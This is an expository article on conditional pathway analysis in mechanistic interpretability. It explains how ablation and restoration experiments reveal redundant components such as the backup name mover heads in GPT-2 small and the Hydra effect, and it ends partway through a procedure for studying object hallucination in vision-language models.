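# Conditional pathway analysis: measuring how redundant components of a neural network interact

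## Why switching off one component at a time misses redundant ones

Conditional pathway analysis measures how groups of components inside a neural network act together. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a trained network does by finding the internal parts responsible. The standard experiment in that field is to switch off one part, run the network again, and record how much worse the answer gets. This works when only one part does the job. But in large networks several parts often do nearly the same job, so removing any one of them changes very little. An analyst who tests parts one at a time may conclude that none of them matters.

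*Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the name "conditional pathway analysis" in a study of models that take both images and text and sometimes report objects that are not in the picture. Researchers have used the broader practice since at least 2022, removing whole groups of components at once and then measuring the remaining ones again to see which had become important.

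### The running sum inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two sublayers. The attention sublayer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. Each head weighs the earlier positions in the text and copies information from them to the current position. The MLP sublayer (short for multilayer perceptron, a small network of artificial neurons) processes each position separately. Neither sublayer overwrites the vector. Both add to it:

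$$z_l = z_{l-1} + a_l + m_l$$

Here $z_l$ is the vector after layer $l$, $a_l$ is the output of the attention sublayer (the sum of its heads' outputs) and $m_l$ is the output of the MLP sublayer. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum and converts it into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

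A component here is any part of the network that adds its output to the running sum: a head, an attention sublayer, an MLP sublayer or a single neuron. A circuit is a set of components that together produce a given behaviour. A pathway is a group of components that an analyst treats as one unit because they seem to carry the same kind of signal; they need not form a chain. Because the outputs are added together, an experimenter can easily change one term and leave the others in place. Redundancy also arises easily, because heads in different layers can add the same signal. Since every later component reads the sum, changing an early term can change what later components add to it.

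### Ablation, restoration and the logit difference

To measure a component's contribution, an experimenter needs a score for the behaviour and two inputs. The score is usually the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. The clean run uses the original input, and the corrupted run uses a version that lacks the information needed for the answer, for example the same sentence with different names.

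Ablation, or noising, starts from the clean run and replaces a component's output with something uninformative. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour et al., 2026) describes it as the current default for judging which components matter. Restoration, or denoising, starts from the corrupted run and puts the component's clean output back. In both cases, the resulting change in the logit difference is the component's indirect effect. Ablating or restoring all members of a group at once gives the group's joint effect.

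The simplest way to switch off a component is to replace its output with zero. However, later components may depend on a head's average output as a constant offset, and removing that offset does damage unrelated to the information the head carries. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found zeroing noisy and instead used an average over related sentences, which preserves whatever is constant across them. Other researchers insert the component's value from a corrupted run, a method known as resample ablation.

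Early experiments that removed one component at a time gave signs of redundancy. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), a review of the field, recounts how Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time in 2019 and found that most contributed very little. Most heads may be idle, or many may overlap, and single removals cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Kadem and Zheng trace the difficulty to common tests of explanations, which assume that removing component A has the same effect whether or not component B is present.

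### Two copies and an output that needs only one

The smallest case where this assumption fails has two identical parts, A and B, which both send the correct answer to an output. A third part, C, plays no role in the task. Suppose the logit difference is 4 when the output receives the signal from at least one of A and B, and 0 when it receives neither.

| Parts removed | Logit difference | Loss |
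|---|---|---|
| none | 4 | 0 |
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 0 |
| A and C | 4 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 4 |

Switching off A or B alone causes a loss of 0, the same as switching off the irrelevant part C. Switching off A and B together causes a loss of 4, which is the whole behaviour. More data or precision in the single tests would not reveal this redundancy, because those tests correctly show that losing either part alone has no effect.

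Wang and colleagues used two identical circuits, A and B, joined by an OR operation, to show how an explanation can pass a test and still leave out half the mechanism. An analyst who has found only A can switch off everything else, see that the behaviour continues, and report that A explains it. They call this explanation faithful because the circuit performs as well as the full model. They therefore added a stricter requirement, completeness, under which the circuit and the full model should also respond alike when the experimenter removes the same components from both. A fails this requirement because removing it leaves the analyst's circuit empty, while the full model still produces the behaviour using B.

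Real components rarely overlap so perfectly. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, describes a less extreme case in which two neurons both raise the activity of a third. Either neuron alone brings the third close to its maximum, and adding the other raises it only slightly more. Ablating either one therefore has a small effect rather than none. Analysts usually keep only the components whose effect exceeds some threshold, so they would still miss both neurons.

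### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 small

The most closely studied case is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues tested it on indirect object identification (IOI), using unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". A simple rule solves the task: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For their ablations, Wang and colleagues took average values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that the rule had no repeated name to discard.

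They then worked backwards from the output. Using path patching, they corrupted only the direct route from one head to the logits, which separates that head's direct effect on the logits from its effect through other heads. They next looked for the heads that feed the ones they had found, and repeated this step towards the input. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. In the usual notation, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

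| Group | Heads | Part in the task |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal a repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repeat by way of the previous-token heads' record |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" (S stands for subject) |
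| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names as the name movers do, but write against them |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little at first, and more once the name movers are gone |

The negative name movers lower the score of the correct answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, which would limit the penalty during training when the model is confidently wrong. These components complicate any account of redundancy, since a behaviour can survive the loss of a component that supports it because the components that oppose it have weakened.

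Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers almost by accident. Most groups in the circuit have several members, so they knocked out all three name movers at once to check for copies they had missed. The logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads had appeared to be the main source of the answer. When the researchers repeated the path patching with the three heads knocked out, heads that had previously contributed only slightly had become the main contributors.

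The backup name movers do not all behave alike. Wang and colleagues picked the eight heads that belonged to no other group and had a direct effect above 2% after the knockout, a cut-off they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like name movers. Two attend equally to both names and copy both, one attends more to the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its score. The negative name movers also changed after the knockout. They lowered the correct name's score by less, and one of them, 10.7, began to raise it. The 5% figure therefore measures the response of the whole network, not just that of the eight backup heads.

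Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later confirmed the basic observation, with different numbers, in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They report that removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

Single ablations would have found only part of this circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted sentences, replacing one head at a time with its value from the corrupted sentence. Name mover 9.9 ranks only 12th, though it ranks first when the experimenter restores heads instead of ablating them. Name mover 9.6 ranks 142nd, because removing it raises the logit difference by 0.47. Backup 9.0 ranks 128th, with an effect of about −0.02. An analyst who kept the 26 heads whose removal hurts most, the same number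 as in the published circuit, would miss one of the three name movers and four of the eight backups. Single ablation therefore detects some of the redundant heads here, whereas it detects none in the toy example, but it underrates some of the most important heads.

### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups were caused by dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so trains it to work when parts fail. If dropout were the only cause, models trained without it should not have similar backups.

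In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They tested it on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and measured two quantities for each layer. The first was the layer's direct contribution to the logit of the model's top answer, which they calculated by passing the layer's output straight through the final conversion to logits. The second was how much that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from other prompts.

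In most layers and for most prompts, ablation did less harm than losing the layer's direct contribution alone would cause, even though ablation may also disrupt later layers. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured every later layer again after each ablation. In one example, they removed the attention sublayer of layer 18, and the attention sublayer of layer 20 then contributed much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Some late MLP sublayers, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

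This result showed that self-repair can occur without dropout. Self-repair is the general term for behaviour that partly survives an ablation because later components change their contribution. The result leaves open whether dropout encourages self-repair in models that use it, such as GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues also worked with whole sublayers, so their data cannot show which heads respond. Their figure of 70% combines the effect of one component doing more with that of an opposing component doing less, and separating the two takes further experiments. In either case, someone searching for a circuit can use the remaining 30% as a signal, but it understates what the ablated layer was doing.

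### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied this problem long before anyone ablated parts of a neural network. Under the counterfactual view of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. In Collins's example from *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter if the bottle would have stayed whole had she not thrown her rock. Researchers apply the same test when they ablate a component and check whether the network's answer changes.

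Mueller applies two well-known difficulties with this test to neural networks. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and both rocks hit it hard enough to break it. The bottle would still break without either one of the throws, so neither throw passes the test. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which overdetermining causes are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. The two-copies toy is an example of overdetermination.

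In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's reaches it. Suzy's throw caused the break, yet the bottle would have broken without it. This case was a serious enough problem for the theory that the philosopher David Lewis, whose version is the best known, later proposed a revision that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes as fairly radical. Mueller counts both the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, because in each case one component acts, and while it acts another has little or no influence on the result.

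Preemption and overdetermination require different searches. With preemption, an analyst who has identified the active component can remove it and look for whatever becomes important next. With overdetermination, neither cause stands out, so the analyst has to search over sets of components. Without some guidance, that search quickly becomes impractical. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples, and about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets in total.

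It is less certain how often networks contain the harder case, simultaneous overdetermination. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated a true instance in a large language model. Components with similar roles usually each add something measurable to the result, so each can in principle be discovered. The IOI circuit does not fit either case neatly. Mueller's account of preemption predicts that ordinary ablation will find the active component and miss the backup, but in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' scores, ordinary ablation ranks one name mover near the bottom and several backups fairly high. The two philosophical cases are best treated as extremes, with most real groups of components somewhere between them.

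### Two senses of "conditional"

Liu and colleagues use "conditional" to mean split by outcome. They asked five vision-language models whether a particular object appeared in a picture, and focused on objects that were absent. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of the image, then restore components to their clean values. For each pathway, they compare the joint effect of restoring its components with the sum of their individual effects, once on the questions the model answered correctly and once on those where it reported an object that was not there. Because the intervention is the same in both groups, the comparison shows whether a pathway that supports right answers behaves the same way when the model is wrong. They found that the pathway stays redundant but its influence changes direction.

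Gong and colleagues condition on a removal. They keep the examples and alter the network, asking how much a component matters once some other group has gone. Write $\Delta(K)$ for the logit difference after ablating a set of components $K$, and $S$ for the group that the analyst removes first, called the primary set. The ordinary effect of a component $u$ and its conditional effect are then

$$E(u) = \Delta(\varnothing) - \Delta(\{u\}), \qquad E(u \mid S) = \Delta(S) - \Delta(S \cup \{u\}).$$

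In the toy example, copy B has an ordinary effect of 4 − 4 = 0. With copy A as the primary set, B's conditional effect is 4 − 0 = 4. The irrelevant part C has an effect of 0 in both cases. A component whose measured importance grows in this way provisionally counts as a backup.

Gong and colleagues proved that a better score for the intact network cannot, in general, replace the extra removal. In their example, two components have the same activation, the same single-ablation effect and the same derivative (the rate at which the output changes with a small change in the component), but only one of them matters once the primary set is removed. Any score built from those three quantities must rate the two equally. The proof concerns a perfectly dormant backup. The IOI backups are not completely dormant, so scores from the intact network may still find some of them, but they are not guaranteed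 to find the rest.

The two senses are compatible, and an analyst can remove a primary set and then examine right and wrong answers separately. In either case the work proceeds in much the same order:

1. Choose the intervention. Ablation and restoration can give opposite impressions of the same redundant group: in the toy, ablating one copy costs nothing, while restoring one copy to a corrupted run brings back the whole signal.
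2. Measure the suspected group as a unit, and compare its joint effect with the sum of the single effects.
3. Resolve any discrepancy into pairs and larger subsets, to see which members overlap and which depend on each other.
4. Condition on a removal: take out a primary set and measure the remaining components again.
5. Check the candidates. A component's effect can grow after a removal simply because the damaged network is easier to disturb.

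## Choosing between ablation and restoration

Ablation tests whether a model needs a component to keep its behaviour, while restoration tests whether the component is enough to bring the behaviour back. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two methods are not symmetric and that researchers underrate the difference. When components overlap in function, the choice of method can determine whether an experimenter detects them at all.

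### Four wirings of two components

Suppose components A and B together produce a behaviour worth one unit of logit difference, so that the clean run scores 1 and the corrupted run scores 0. They could combine in four simple ways. Either one may suffice (OR), as in the toy example with two copies. The output may need both (AND). A may feed B, and only B writes to the output (a chain). Or each may independently add half a unit. The table lists the effects of ablating or restoring A alone, B alone and both. The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the two single effects.

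| Wiring | Ablating A, B, both | Interaction | Restoring A, B, both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either suffices (OR) | 0, 0, 1 | +1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Both needed (AND) | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 0, 0, 1 | +1 |
| A feeds B (chain) | 1, 1, 1 | −1 | 1, 1, 1 | −1 |
| Additive | ½, ½, 1 | 0 | ½, ½, 1 | 0 |

The first two rows follow Heimersheim and Nanda's interpretation. Ablating one component at a time identifies both members of an AND pair but neither member of an OR pair, while restoring one at a time does the reverse. Heimersheim and Nanda compare redundant backup heads to OR and components that work in series to AND.

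A pure chain differs from AND under restoration. If the experimenter restores A in the corrupted run, B receives the clean signal and the output recovers. Restoring B also recovers the output, even though A is still corrupted, because B's clean value comes from a run in which A was intact. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the restored value of a late component includes the effects of everything upstream of it.

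Parallel copies and a chain both give −1 under restoration, and a chain and an AND pair both give −1 under ablation. Neither method alone can therefore distinguish all four wirings, but the two signs together can.

The algebra explains why the signs flip in some rows and not in others. Write $f_{ab}$ for the score when A is in state $a$ and B in state $b$, with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. If neither component feeds the other, then

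$$\text{ablation interaction} = f_{01} + f_{10} - f_{11} - f_{00},$$

$$\text{restoration interaction} = f_{11} + f_{00} - f_{01} - f_{10}.$$

These are the same four scores with opposite signs, because ablating A in the clean run leaves the same state as restoring B in the corrupted run. In a chain, ablating A also corrupts B, so the two states differ and the symmetry no longer holds. Two negative interactions therefore suggest that one component feeds the other. In a real network the symmetry is only approximate, because many other components also differ between the two runs.

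Real circuits also mix the four wirings. In a made-up example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads the combination and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted run replaces both words, restoring the head has no effect because the neuron still lacks "Peace", but restoring the neuron is enough to recover the prediction. The interaction between head and neuron is then −1 under ablation and 0 under restoration, which matches no row of the table. If the corrupted run replaces only "Nobel", restoring either component is enough and the pair looks like a chain, so the wiring an experimenter infers depends on the prompts as well as the network.

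Path patching can help with ambiguous cases. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that look identical when an experimenter patches whole components. In one, A affects the output only through B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Patching just the direct connection from A to the output changes the output only in the second arrangement.

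### Sorting connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) use the asymmetry in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* to sort the connections between a circuit's components. Each receiving component has several senders, and an intervention changes only what the receiver gets from one of them. The other senders keep their values, so the chain case in the table does not occur. The remaining three wirings are AND, OR and what they call ADDER gates.

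A small transformer illustrates the difference. Two heads each output 1, and a function $m$ acts on their sum $x$. The function ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0.

- AND: $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x-1)$, which gives 0, 0 and 1 for zero, one and two active heads.
- OR: $m(x) = 1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which gives 0, 1 and 1.
- ADDER: $m(x) = \text{ReLU}(x)$, which gives 0, 1 and 2. (Chen and colleagues give the second head an output of 1.5 here, to tell the heads apart.)

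The heads do the same thing in the first two cases, and only the function applied to their sum differs. The AND curve is flat and then rises, while the OR curve rises and then flattens.

Chen and colleagues sort a real model's connections by running a circuit-finding algorithm once with ablation and once with restoration, then comparing the two lists. They label a connection AND if only ablation finds it, OR if only restoration finds it, and ADDER if both do. This at most doubles the computation the search needs. The lists should be about equally long, because a much longer ablation list would include ADDER connections that the shorter restoration list left out, and the method would mislabel them as AND. The best ratio they found was between 1.03 and 1.12 ablation connections for every restoration connection, so they used equal numbers.

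Chen and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 small with three algorithms. ACDC removes connections one by one and keeps those whose removal matters. EAP estimates all the effects at once from gradients. EdgePruning learns which connections it can switch off. To check the labels on IOI, they removed one or two connections from the same receiver and measured the receiver's remaining effect on the output as a KL divergence, which quantifies how far apart two probability distributions are. The last column below shows the ablation interaction calculated from their figures.

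| Label | Both kept | One removed | Both removed | Ablation interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0 | −0.44 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 or 0.27 | 0 | +0.26 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0 | +0.03 |

The signs match the truth table. Some of this agreement follows from the sorting, which labels a connection OR partly because removing it alone has little effect. The joint removals are better evidence because the sorting does not determine the effect of removing two connections together.

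Chen and colleagues also removed whole circuits from the model and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Removing a circuit that includes the redundant parts should leave little of the behaviour. With EAP circuits of 1,000 connections, accuracy on IOI after removal was 0.39 for the circuit found by ablation, 0.29 for restoration and 0.26 for the combination. With ACDC the figures were 0.40, 0.34 and 0.33. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding restoration. EAP gains the most because it estimates each connection's effect with all the others intact, and so misses OR connections altogether. ACDC usually finds one connection of each OR gate, because once it has discarded the first, the second becomes indispensable. Which one it keeps depends on the search order, which partly explains why repeated runs return different circuits. Over 30 random seeds, the combined method gave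 more consistent circuits than ablation alone.

Combining ablation and restoration has a smaller effect on faithfulness. Circuits found by restoration alone reproduce the model's behaviour worst, and in a May 2025 preprint of the paper, Chen and colleagues concede that the combined circuits are not significantly more faithful than those from ablation. The extra run is useful mainly for finding and labelling redundant parts.

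The labels also fit what researchers already knew about IOI. OR gates almost always join senders with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually join senders with different functions. An induction head, for example, needs input from both duplicate-token and previous-token heads. Chen and colleagues note that there may be other gates the method cannot identify, such as XOR, in which the receiver responds to either of two inputs but not to both together.

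### Splitting a head's ablation effect

The same comparison works for a single component if everything else in the network takes the place of B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass, since the running sum carries it around the component. Write $Y_{rm}$ for the logit difference, where $r$ is the state of the bypass and $m$ is the state of the component's output, again with 1 for clean and 0 for corrupted. Later layers recompute from whatever they receive. Four runs give everything needed:

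- $Y_{11}$ is the clean run.
- $Y_{10}$ is the clean run with the component ablated.
- $Y_{01}$ is the corrupted run with the component restored.
- $Y_{00}$ is the corrupted run.

Ablation measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and restoration measures the pure indirect effect (PIE). Their difference is the interaction between the component and the rest of the model (INT):

$$\text{NIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{PIE} = Y_{01} - Y_{00},$$

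$$\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00}.$$

The identity NIE = PIE + INT follows from simple subtraction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that PIE is the effect that travels through the component alone, with the bypass held at its corrupted values. Researchers usually interpret an ablation score as this effect, but the score also includes INT.

INT has the same form as the restoration interaction above, so its sign follows the restoration column of the truth table. It is negative when the rest of the model can substitute for the component and positive when the component depends on the rest of the model. The signs are easy to confuse because the interaction between two redundant components has the opposite sign under ablation.

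The table shows the ablation scores of some IOI heads, ranked among all 144 heads, alongside the other two quantities. The sentence pairs are the same as before. As in Wang and colleagues' ablations, the corrupted sentences contain three unrelated names.

| Head | Group | PIE (rank) | INT | NIE (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
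| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 | 0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | +1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 (62) | +0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

For name mover 9.9 the sum is 2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294. Removing this head from a clean run lowers the metric about a ninth as much as restoring it to a corrupted run raises it, because the rest of the model makes up for most of the loss. This is why the head falls from rank 1 to rank 12. Finding out which other components make up for the loss requires measurements on particular pairs, which INT does not provide.

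The earlier heads in the circuit show the opposite failure. Induction head 5.5 ranks second under ablation, yet restoring it changes almost nothing. This is because in a corrupted sentence such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to", the name movers have neither "Mary" nor "John" to copy, so the head's signal that a name is repeated cannot raise one above the other. Ablation places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in its top 26, while restoration places only 5.5 there.

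Each direction therefore misses a different part of the circuit. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' rankings, the top 26 heads under ablation include 19 of the 26 in the published circuit, and the top 26 under restoration include 14. Together the two lists include 23, but they contain between 35 and 42 candidate heads that need further tests. The three missing heads are the two negative name movers and backup 11.2, which all lower the correct answer's score relative to the wrong one. They have large negative effects and rank near the bottom both times, so an analyst who ranks heads by the absolute size of their effects would notice them too.

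PIE also varies widely across sentence pairs. For 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation is larger than its average, so a head's average effect may be of little use for predicting its effect on a particular sentence.

### Why the two directions sometimes agree

The size of INT depends on how different the clean and corrupted runs are, and on how the later layers combine what they receive. Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs and $\delta_B$ the change in its bypass. Let $\Psi$ be the function by which the later layers turn the running sum into a logit difference. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

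$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\|.$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the running sums in the four runs. The maximum is over the same parallelogram.

The proof treats INT as the difference between NIE and PIE. NIE is the change in the output when the component goes from corrupted to clean while the bypass is clean, and PIE is the same change while the bypass is corrupted. INT therefore measures how the component's effect depends on the bypass. Integrating the mixed second derivative of the output as both go from corrupted to clean gives exactly INT.

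Suppose the sum $z$ is a single number that starts at zero, the component moves it by $m$, and the bypass moves it by $b$. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, INT is $(m+b)^2 - m^2 - b^2 = 2mb$, so doubling either movement doubles the interaction. If $\Psi(z) = 3z$, INT is $3(m+b) - 3m - 3b = 0$ however far apart the runs are, because later layers that act linearly add the two contributions. In the toy gates, likewise, the AND curve bends upwards and gives a positive INT, while the OR curve bends downwards and gives a negative one.

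Vaidyanathan and colleagues then compared the two rankings of heads on several tasks, using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In GPT-2 small, the correlation was 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the corruption switches one word between singular and plural. On IOI it was 0.919 when the corruption swapped the names, and 0.509 when it replaced them all with new ones. With new names, it fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. If direction makes no difference on an easy task, the same may not hold for another task or a larger model.

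Artificial test cases can give false reassurance in the same way. Researchers often evaluate circuit-finding methods on transformers that a tool called Tracr compiles from short programs, because the correct circuit is known. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of 129 such programs. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the running sum, so most contributions simply add up. A method could score well on these models and still fail on a trained network with redundant heads.

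Using very similar prompts avoids the disagreement between ablation and restoration but hides much of the circuit. With swapped names, all four induction heads, including 5.5, drop out of the top 26 in the ablation ranking. A sentence with swapped names still contains a repeated name, so much of what these heads detect is the same in both runs. Ablation and restoration agree on these prompts partly because the experiment no longer tests the mechanism.

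### What to put in a component's place

The result depends on the inserted value as well as on whether the component is ablated or restored. Deleting a component measures its absolute level on the current input, while replacing its output with the value from another input measures the contrast between the two inputs. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) shows that these quantities differ even when all contributions add up, and that neither bounds the other.

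In an example based on Khemais's construction, a model has two components and answers P when their outputs sum to a positive number and N when the sum is negative. On one input each component outputs −0.5, so the sum is −1 and the answer is N. On another input each outputs +1, and the answer is P. Replacing one component's output on the first input with its output on the second raises the sum to +0.5 and changes the answer to P. Deleting one component instead leaves a sum of −0.5, so the answer stays N. Replacement suggests that either component controls the decision, while deletion suggests that neither matters, even though neither component has compensated for the other.

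Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the inserted value, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or may conflict with the other signals those layers receive. To limit spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that harms the model least and compare other replacements with it. They test attention heads and MLP sublayers in GPT-2 small on IOI, and measure damage as the departure from the intact model's predictions.

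| Replacement | Best constant's damage as a share of this replacement's, median component |
|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Average over the task's sentences | 33.0% |
| Value from another sentence of the task, chosen at random | 17.7% |
| Value from a matched sentence with new names | 88.9% |

For the median component, almost nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing came from the unnatural value of zero, not from the missing information. This can distort measurements of redundancy. Zeroing several components at once may disrupt the later layers by more than the sum of the separate disruptions, which is the same pattern that redundant components produce.

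Values from a matched sentence come closest to the best constant. The matched sentence keeps the grammar and most of the words of the original, so the inserted signal usually fits with the rest of the run. Li and Janson point out that such values may also leave useful information in place, because they still depend on the original sentence. The best constant avoids this, but it changes with the set of components removed, so an analyst studying groups would have to search for it again for every combination.

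Another reason to use matched sentences is that they allow both ablation and restoration. Zeros and constants don't come from a particular input, so there is no corrupted run in which to restore the clean value. Vaidyanathan and colleagues note that PIE and INT are therefore undefined under mean ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), which introduced ACDC, also favors values from other inputs, arguing that zeros and averages take the model too far from activations it actually produces.

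Averages remain useful as a check. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions between four early MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small, using both averages and values from matched prompts as replacements. The task was to give a year later than a given one. All six pairs had the same sign under both methods, and the sizes differed by less than 0.05. A finding whose sign depends on the replacement would deserve much less confidence.

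Random noise, which Liu and colleagues use to corrupt images, needs more care. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the outcome depends heavily on the amount of noise, and cite a well-known experiment on factual recall in which slightly weaker noise left the model able to give the correct answer. An experimenter should first confirm that the corrupted run has lost the behaviour.

### Choosing the prompts and the score

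Comparing two prompts can reveal only the components that respond to the difference between them. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Using values from "The Louvre is in" helps locate the components that handle the landmark. Using values from an Italian version of the sentence locates the components that register the language, but may not affect recall of the fact.

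On IOI, changing the names but keeping the pattern shows where the model stores the names. Replacing the second "John" with a third name shows which components depend on the repetition. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes like these when searching for components, and a wide range of changes when testing a finished explanation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that the choice of corrupted run, like the choice of direction, can lead to different circuits for the same model and task. Reports of redundancy should specify the corrupted prompts and ideally include a repeat of the measurement with at least one other kind.

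The choice of score can make independent components appear to interact. Suppose that two independent components each add 2 to the logit difference, that the model chooses between only two answers, and that the corrupted run has a logit difference of 0. In logits, the interaction is zero in both directions. In probabilities, the right answer has a probability of 98.2% with both components, 88.1% with one and 50% with neither. Ablating one component lowers the probability by 10.1 percentage points and ablating both lowers it by 48.2, so the interaction is +28.0 points. Restoring one raises it by 38.1 points and restoring both raises it by 48.2, so the interaction is −28.0 points. An OR pair produces the same pattern of signs, but here the pattern comes entirely from converting logits into probabilities.

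Accuracy can also hide a component's effect, since it records only whether the answer crosses a threshold. In the example based on Khemais's construction, deleting one component leaves the answer unchanged but moves the underlying score halfway to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because it is continuous and roughly additive across components. But it can mislead under restoration. The corrupted run often favours the wrong answer, so an intervention that merely disrupts the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and look like a recovery. They advise also recording the two answers' scores separately, to check that the right answer's score has risen.

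## Comparing a pathway's joint effect with the sum of its parts

Liu and colleagues developed a fixed procedure for models that answer questions about pictures. It uses restoration to compare a pathway's joint effect with the sum of its components' individual effects.

### Sorting sublayers into two pathways

The questions come from POPE, a benchmark for object hallucination, in which a model reports an object that is not in the picture. According to *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), POPE uses 500 photographs from MSCOCO, an image collection labeled with 80 kinds of object. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about absent ones. Liu and colleagues used the adversarial version, which chooses the absent objects that most often appear alongside those in the picture. For example, a photograph of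 a dining table might come with a question about a chair when there is none.

The experiments covered five models: Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, InternVL3-8B and InternVL3-14B. Four of them turn the image into visual tokens and process these alongside the text tokens. Llama-3.2-Vision-11B instead receives image information through eight cross-attention layers.

1. Run the model on the picture and the question, and record the output of every attention and MLP sublayer. This is the clean run.
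2. Add random noise to all the visual tokens before the first layer, with three times the standard deviation of the tokens themselves. In this corrupted run, accuracy falls to about 50%, the level of guessing.
3. Restore one sublayer to its clean output and record the change in the logit difference. Repeat this for every sublayer (56 to 96 of them, depending on the model) on 1,000 questions.
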